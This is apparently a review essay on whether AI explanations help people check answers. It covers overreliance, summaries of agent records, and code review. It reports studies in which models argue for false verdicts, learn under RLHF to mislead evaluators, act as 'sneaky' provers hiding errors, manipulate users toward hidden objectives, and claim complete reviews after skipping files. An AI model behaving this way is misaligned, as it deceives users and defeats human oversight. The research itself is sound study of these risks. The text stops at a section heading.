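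How much an explanation helps the reader check an answer also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the model must say which is nearest, a path to one of them proves very little, because the reader would still have to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. This suggests that arguments for several answers should be useful when the reader can check each of them. Readers could not do that with the two paragraphs about Joe Torre's ranking.

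An experiment by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, is part of the background to this argument. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions, but in those studies the model was much more accurate than the people, who could do better just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead matched the model's accuracy to that of people working alone. On the beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. When the model was wrong, explaining its recommended answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on the book reviews.

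Fok and Weld then reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the person and model together did not do better than either alone. They did in the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, but people did just as well without the explanations.

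The pattern is very neat, perhaps because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the studies' results were published. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always say that an explanation that helped allowed some checking.

Applying the theory to later experiments is more informative. The theory fits the exam study, where Palod and colleagues deliberately chose readers who mostly couldn't check the answers, and no explanation clearly improved those readers' judgement. It also fits Kim and colleagues' results on sources, since a link gives readers somewhere to check the answer, which an explanation alone does not.

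The theory explains the fact-checking study less well. The Wikipedia passages were the most useful single aid, as predicted, but people who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the model alone. Being able to check the model's verdicts wasn't enough for complementary performance, perhaps because some evidence was missing and the reading took effort. People who saw only the one-sided explanation also told right verdicts from wrong ones better than people with no aid. This is probably partly because they noticed contradictions in the text, which could count as a limited form of verification.

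### What this implies for faithfulness

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than being able to check the answer. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights an encyclopedia sentence that gives this birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence, even if the model had memorised the fact and never used the page. But suppose a model wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the words that led it to do so, which praise the special effects. The highlighting is faithful, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlighted words gets a good reason to believe a wrong answer.

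Bansal and colleagues have some evidence that fits this. For the reviews, they compared LIME's highlights of influential words with phrases that one of the researchers had picked as persuasive, which had no connection to how the model worked. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. For the law questions, a researcher wrote all the explanations, partly from a study guide, including sensible-sounding arguments for wrong options. People were more likely to accept the model's wrong answers when they saw these arguments. Deliberately false explanations can exploit the same tendency.

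Readers may not realise how little such an explanation reveals about the model. Kim and colleagues stress that they do not assume ChatGPT's explanations are faithful, yet many of the 16 people they observed took them as descriptions of how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations went step by step or cited sources. Believing that an explanation is faithful may make it more persuasive to readers without giving them any new way to check it.

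A faithful explanation could still help indirectly by revealing that the model relied on something plainly irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lung when diagnosing lung cancer. Fok and Weld accept that this should raise concern, but they think it seldom improves decisions. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a model with a bad reason may still be right. A doctor who sees that the model relied on the mark knows not to rely on the diagnosis, but must still examine the scan to find out whether the patient has cancer.

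Their argument is about accepting or rejecting one answer. They recognise that faithful explanations can help people debug or audit a model, or learn its habits over time. Those uses include finding flaws in how the model decided, such as copying a right answer from the prompt, which checking the answer can't reveal.

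## Explanations that deceive or are trained to persuade

The bad explanations described so far were mostly a model's own mistakes or errors researchers planted. A model can also argue for something false on request. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such arguments change what people believe about news headlines.

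### Deceptive fact-checking

Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating they saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some people saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because".

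According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the headline was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. These estimates come from a regression with several interacting variables, so they aren't simple changes in the average rating. But all four are statistically significant, and participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, so this is good evidence that a deceptive explanation persuades people more than a deceptive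 verdict alone.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. This finding is weaker because they hadn't planned the comparison, and because deceptive explanations may have had more room to change ratings. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most first ratings leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations would move people further even if both kinds were equally convincing. Danry and colleagues instead suggest that deceptive explanations had more effect because false claims are more novel or more emotional.

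An earlier version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), reported 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it included a second group who judged trivia. The effect sizes are the same in both versions and describe only the headlines, so they are based on 589 people and 11,780 ratings. At least one trivia item looks unreliable. The earlier version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation was right.

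The logic of an explanation also seemed to matter, at least for false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. The bus tour explanation is invalid, since an organisation could announce the tour without announcing "Abort-a-Palooza". People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanations were invalid than when they were valid (−0.35). For true headlines, the difference was not significant, and the estimate (−0.31) was in the wrong direction, because people should believe a true headline more when the argument against it is invalid. It is therefore too early to say that people generally see through bad logic.

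None of the personal traits measured clearly protected people from being deceived. Scores on a test of resisting an obvious but wrong first answer made no significant difference. People who trusted the AI more were more affected by deceptive verdicts, but trust didn't significantly change how much the explanations added to that effect. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

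The study varied whether the AI was honest about the world, not whether its explanations were faithful. GPT-3 received each verdict in its instructions and wrote a justification for it, so even the honest explanations didn't report where the verdict came from. A faithful explanation of a deceptive verdict would have been something like "my instructions were to call this true". No participant saw an explanation like that, so we can't tell from this experiment whether faithfulness would have protected people.

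### Training that rewards approval

A model might also learn to persuade without anyone asking it to. Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can teach the model to make its answers convincing even when they are wrong.

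*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two small models that are now long out of date. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was far too long to read in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

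Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question-answering task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on the preferences of users who compare chatbots on a public website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple tests that people tend to write.

| Task and reward | Outputs approved | People's judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
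|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models gave hardly any more right answers, but people accepted more of the answers as right. People also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward, about half of the answers were right both before and after training, which implies that people's sensitivity (d′) fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments after training were less accurate than chance.

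The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues examined the outputs, they found that the question-answering model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other before training. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

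In the fact-checking study, contradictions helped people reject some of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations. Training that rewards approval can remove these contradictions while leaving the answer wrong.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

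### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Wen and colleagues present their setup as standard practice, but it is the part of the study that has held up worst. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and classified about 86% to 88% as no longer containing enough information to settle the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the passage, so they had no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

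Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. They also found, using the original code, that the reward rose while accuracy didn't. When they switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and supplied the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They blame the original result entirely on the missing information, but one of their tests doesn't fit this explanation. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model's score no longer rose as its accuracy fell. The older model or its instructions may therefore have contributed too. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, a limit that might by itself have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the tests with people.

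According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the original paper didn't mention it, and a developer who noticed that a model didn't have access to the text it was answering questions about would normally fix the problem.

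The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but the evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue better without becoming more accurate. The criticism also suggests that we should expect this problem when neither the model nor its scorer can tell what is true. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers in a further test, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

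### Training solutions to be easy to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and stranger. It would solve the same problem in several ways, and late in training much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged these solutions as when they judged less optimised ones.

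Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were *legible*, meaning clear enough that a reader would notice any error. They trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The prover had two roles:

- In the helpful role, it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
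- In the sneaky role, it tried to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

Each round first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover in both roles against the new verifier. A trick that worked in one round became training data for the verifier in the next, so the sneaky prover had to find another.

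The prover's reward depended on how convincing a solution was compared with its other attempts at the same problem:

relative score = verifier's score − average score of the prover's attempts

If a solution's relative score was positive, the prover gained that amount when the solution fitted its role and lost it when it didn't. If the score was zero or less, the reward was −1 either way. For example, if the helpful prover writes two solutions that each score 0.5 above average, one right and one wrong, it gains 0.5 for the right one and loses 0.5 for the wrong one. It loses a full point for a solution that scores below average, even if the solution is right.

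To test whether this helped people and not only the verifier, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without a calculator. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds of training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from the model before training, and more of them were correct.

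Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, so the improvement didn't come just from people being more willing to accept them. This is one of the few results in which changing how a model writes made people better at catching its errors. The maths was easy, though, and we don't know how people would do with harder problems or more time.

The results for the sneaky prover are much less reliable. Its errors became subtler over time. An early solution had several arithmetic errors. A later one, about sharing the cost of paint, had an orderly explanation and only one error. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which meant buying four gallons instead of three. The paper's abstract reports that people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. But this finding comes from a pilot with only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month,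 so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot "potentially flawed".

Legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss that the researchers call a *legibility tax*. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved about half the improvement from training for correctness alone. The method also requires problems with known answers, at least during training, so it would be hard to use for moral advice or political claims.

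### Easy to check is not the same as faithful

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legible solutions from explanations of how a model reasoned. A legible solution lets the reader check whether the answer follows, even if the model found it another way. For example, a model that copies a right answer from its prompt can still write legible working. A long, messy trace might be closer to what the model did but much harder to check.

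*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a form that is easy to check. The solver's own solution then only has to be correct. But the reader sees the translator's text, which is written after the answer and can be easy to check without revealing a shortcut or hint that the solver used.

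Kirchner and colleagues suggested a similar division of labour, partly because they worried that training a model's own reasoning to look good could teach it to hide its intentions. If so, using a translator might help keep that reasoning more faithful for someone else to inspect, even though the explanation given to the user isn't faithful.

### Warnings about a manipulative model

A hidden aim matters most when a model gives personal advice, where there may be no answer to check. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people talked to either a neutral AI agent or a manipulative one. In one comparison, 13.2% of people who had talked to a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, in their feedback. The share was 28.9% among people whose agent also had a set of manipulation strategies, but the difference was not statistically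 significant. Some people may have noticed the influence without mentioning it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether it helps to tell people how and why a model is manipulating them. The 488 participants asked for advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics during the conversation, highlights the wording involved and identifies the hidden incentive behind it. On average, their beliefs shifted towards the model's objective 78% less than those of participants without these disclosures.

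They also rated the advice as more biased and the agent as less ethical and less reliable. In an earlier trial with 12 people, one participant said the labels helped because they had felt the agent was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

This is a large effect, and the disclosures resembled a faithful explanation in that they named the objective behind the advice. However, everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so we can't tell whether the disclosures helped people recognise manipulation or simply made them distrust the agent. Falsely accusing an honest agent might have had much the same effect. The experiment also didn't separate naming the hidden incentive from labelling the tactics, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from learning the model's real aim.

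A smaller study found that warnings can change what people do without making them better at reporting manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used tactics such as flattery and favouring particular brands. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn the user through an animated dog. Of the five groups, one had no help, two learned about the tactics beforehand, and two received warnings when the program detected a tactic. One group in each pair also had to write a response.

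People without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received warnings during the conversation but didn't have to respond to them followed 53.7%, and were the only group that differed significantly from the group without help. People who had to respond to the same warnings followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

Even with warnings, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the typical person in each of the five groups flagged nothing. Reported awareness didn't differ significantly between groups. People flagged only 4% of flattering or overly agreeable messages, although this tactic led to the highest compliance, at 77%. The warnings would have seemed useless if the researchers had measured only detection and not compliance. But the drop in compliance doesn't prove better judgement, because people may also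 have become more cautious about the AI's good suggestions.

Warnings don't always have even this effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce its influence. In another experiment they cite, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. A "Sponsored" label accurately discloses the motive, but shoppers can't learn from it whether the product is bad or which one to buy instead.

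Both DISARM and AI Watchdog supply their warnings from outside the model, so neither experiment tested whether people could catch manipulation by reading the model's own reasoning. The reasoning would have to mention the hidden objective for people to catch it this way, and models often fail to mention even a hint given in a multiple-choice question.

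## Reading effort and explanation length

A model's reasoning may mention a hidden objective or a misleading hint, but this only helps people who read that part. Traces can run to thousands of words, and people often use a model to save time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, overreliance is often a choice rather than a fixed human weakness, and explanations reduce it only when they make checking easy enough.

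### When checking is worth the effort

In simplified form, a person checks an answer if

chance of an error × loss avoided by checking > verification cost

*Verification cost* is the time and effort it takes to check the answer using the explanation. The loss avoided depends on how much harm an error would do and how likely the check is to reveal it. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state this formula. They compare three strategies: doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer, and relying on it without checking. They assume that people weigh these strategies without consciously calculating.

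A more faithful explanation could lead people to catch fewer errors if it takes longer to check. In an invented example, an accountant thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's figure is wrong, and a missed error would mean 100 minutes of extra work. A short explanation takes 4 minutes to check and reveals 60% of errors, so checking it saves an expected 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6 minutes of extra work. That is more than 4, so the accountant checks. A longer, more faithful explanation takes 12 minutes to check and would reveal 90% of errors, so checking it would save an expected 0.10 × 0.90 × 100 = 9 minutes. That is less than 12, so the accountant accepts the figure unchecked and catches none of the errors, compared with 60% with the short explanation.

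If an error wasted 200 minutes instead of 100, reading the longer explanation would be worthwhile again (0.10 × 180 = 18). But if the short explanation convinced the accountant that the chance of an error was only 5%, even 4 minutes would be too long (0.05 × 60 = 3). So a long explanation can discourage checking both by taking more time and by making the answer seem less likely to be wrong.

Real readers can also skim or stop halfway, and they rarely know in advance how long a check will take or how much they will learn from it.

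### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the fault. The experiments varied how hard the fault was to find, but not how faithfully the path described a real model.

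The main measure was overreliance. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds, so they are converted to odds ratios here. With an odds ratio of 5.7, for example, someone who accepts 15% of wrong suggestions when the path is shown would accept about 50% without it.

The first experiment (340 people) varied the difficulty of the maze. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze.

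| Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, without the path compared with having it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 1.2 times | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 15.8 |

The path clearly helped on hard mazes. People who saw it also made more correct decisions overall, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations make no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for those mazes is far too wide to show this. The estimates rise with difficulty, as the account predicts, but the intervals overlap and the researchers didn't test the trend directly.

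In the second experiment, 170 new people saw the path written out beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). The researchers compared them with the 170 people from the first experiment who had seen it highlighted. On medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the written path as with the highlighted one. Both versions gave the same information, but only the highlighted path, which was easier to check, worked better than no explanation. The two groups joined the study at different times, but this is still the most relevant of the five experiments for long reasoning traces.

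The third experiment was exploratory and added 31 people, all on hard mazes. For 16 of them, a wrong path stopped at the wall. For the other 15, it turned blue after crossing the wall, and these people never accepted a wrong suggestion. That 0% comes from only about 45 decisions, about three per person. Besides making checking easier, the blue line marked the error, so drawing it required knowing that the AI was wrong.

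In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus. The highlighted path helped again.

The fifth experiment (76 people) measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between a maze with only a suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, for fewer credits. After each choice, the software adjusted the smaller reward to find the amount at which the person had no preference. Someone who ended up at 60 credits was giving up 40 for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. Each difference was worth two cents at most, since 100 credits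 were worth no more than 10 cents. The results show that people notice how much effort an explanation saves, but not that they use it to check the answer. They might also pay for an explanation because it makes them feel safer accepting the answer.

It is unclear how well the account applies to ordinary text. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer. They stopped them early because the effect didn't look large. They suspect that even the longer passages, at five paragraphs, were too easy to skim. They may be right, but the evidence for the account still comes from mazes, where a path through a wall is indisputably wrong.

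Making an explanation easier to read also doesn't necessarily make the answer easier to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. Among its 274 participants, none of the three styles improved reliance on the AI compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the model easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

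### Separating length from information

A longer explanation may contain more information or just more words. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) varied the amount of information. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model that used either two or eight features. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw how the model calculated it. For a model this simple, the calculation is a complete and perfectly faithful explanation.

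People who saw the calculation were less likely to correct the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, with people too busy with the calculation to notice what was odd about the apartment. They ran a fourth experiment to test this, and in the part without extra help, people who saw the calculation corrected fewer large mistakes, as before. Looking back at their first two experiments, the researchers found that people who saw the calculation with all eight features did worst both at predicting the model's output and at estimating the price.

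This is one of the few studies to compare people who saw a perfectly faithful explanation with people who saw none. The explanation made people worse at catching the model's large mistakes. The experiments involved several thousand people, and the main result replicated. The comparison of eight features with two is weaker evidence, because the researchers hadn't planned to analyse it for signs of overload.

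*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations instead. Its experiments involved 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). The model first chose an answer, then explained it in response to a second prompt. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most of them couldn't have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, which opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence.

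Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate, since the model had chosen each answer before it wrote the explanation. In the formula above, the extra length lowered the apparent chance of an error without changing the real one. People didn't necessarily become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence could have risen equally for both, but people who feel more confident are likely to check less.

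An opening phrase that matched the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) was more useful than extra length. With it, people's estimates became more accurate and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. The phrase would probably help less in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so readers learned more from the phrase than they would if a model were nearly always confident.

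### Reading the record of a web agent

Length is a bigger problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may leave a long record to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that software developers do little monitoring while an agent works and mostly review the result afterwards.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Its standard display lists its plan and every action, with screenshots and short summaries in between.

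In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in five of ten, and comparing the cost of aquarium passes with daily tickets in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant who read it believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right total. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside the state and wouldn't get the resident price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching.

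Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Some had doubts but didn't look into them. One person noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the point of the task, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to summarise the record

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The citation design was a short text that linked each claim to screenshots. The specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants could still open the full record. For some answers, saying there wasn't enough information counted as a correct judgment.

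| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because an agent can choose sensible steps and then carry one out badly. People judged correctly most often with the specification, but they also took the longest and opened the full record most often. However, each design had its own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. No group had only the full record, so this study can't show whether a summary is better than none.

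The third study made that comparison more directly. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with a new interface that added a specification to the full record. Each item in the specification linked to the relevant text and screenshots, and a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Half of the answers were wrong.

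| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time to judge, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1–7), when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper doesn't list how many wrong answers people caught, but its averages imply that they caught the same number with either display, and that the small difference in accuracy came from two right answers they rejected with the standard display. They seemed to find errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few people this could be chance. Most worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new interface than with the standard display. With the new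 interface, people were also more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. A summary can be faithful to the record and still make a false claim more convincing.

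Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so people might catch fewer errors outside the study with either display.

### Checking a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people behave when they must decide for themselves what to check. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect in the last two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

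Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they left in place.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the automatic checks, so few of these failures came from not checking at all. But in 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. People recognised the defect in 30 of these 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

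In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The formula above treats verification effort mainly as time, but this test takes only a moment to run, and the hard part was thinking of it.

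People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that spending longer would have helped people resolve more of them. People who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

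Some of the results fit the idea that people weigh effort against expected gain. One participant called the tasks low stakes and said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may make people expect another error, and one success may reassure them. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and overall, people resolved roughly the same share of silent defects before an obvious failure as after one. People also did better in the second half of the session (51% compared with 28%), after they had seen how their first three solutions had done.

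Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the agent's explanations or report a false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code. Their study therefore shows where checking fails, but not whether more faithful explanations would have helped.

### Whether a summary keeps the evidence

People may read a summary when they won't read a full record, but the summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed the fault. As an invented example, suppose the full record always contains that detail, and readers reach it in 30% of full records but in 90% of the summaries that include it. The summary then helps people catch more faults only if it includes the detail more than a third of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.90). Even a fairly incomplete summary can therefore be better than a complete record that few people read through.

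The full record often contains evidence of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one run, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The researchers checked 11 runs by hand but report no systematic human check of the annotations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

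A summary of that run might easily include "gyms verified" but omit "simulated", the one word that would make a reader suspicious. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". The risk is greater when agents describe their own work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

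Young found that final answers also often leave out a misleading hint that the trace mentions. With the newest models, readers often see only a summary of the trace and can't read the original.

A summary that lists what the agent couldn't find or didn't check would address this more directly than one that describes what it did. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred the specification because the other two designs suggested a confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should point out which requirements nobody has tested. Such a list would have helped with the refunds, because the reader would have known what to test without reading more of the record. But the list only works if whoever writes it knows what the agent left out, and neither study tested such a list on its own.

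## Expertise and prior beliefs

Telling readers which requirements nobody has tested helps only if they can think of a good test, which depends partly on what they already know. Subject knowledge, knowledge of how AI models work and practice in checking can all matter, and people often have one without the others. A radiologist may know what pneumonia looks like without knowing that models can learn shortcuts, and the reverse may be true of a computer scientist. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) studied how subject knowledge affects what people want from an explanation. Its experiment is one of the few to vary faithfulness, or at least a label for it, separately from plausibility.

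### Doctors, students and a faithfulness score

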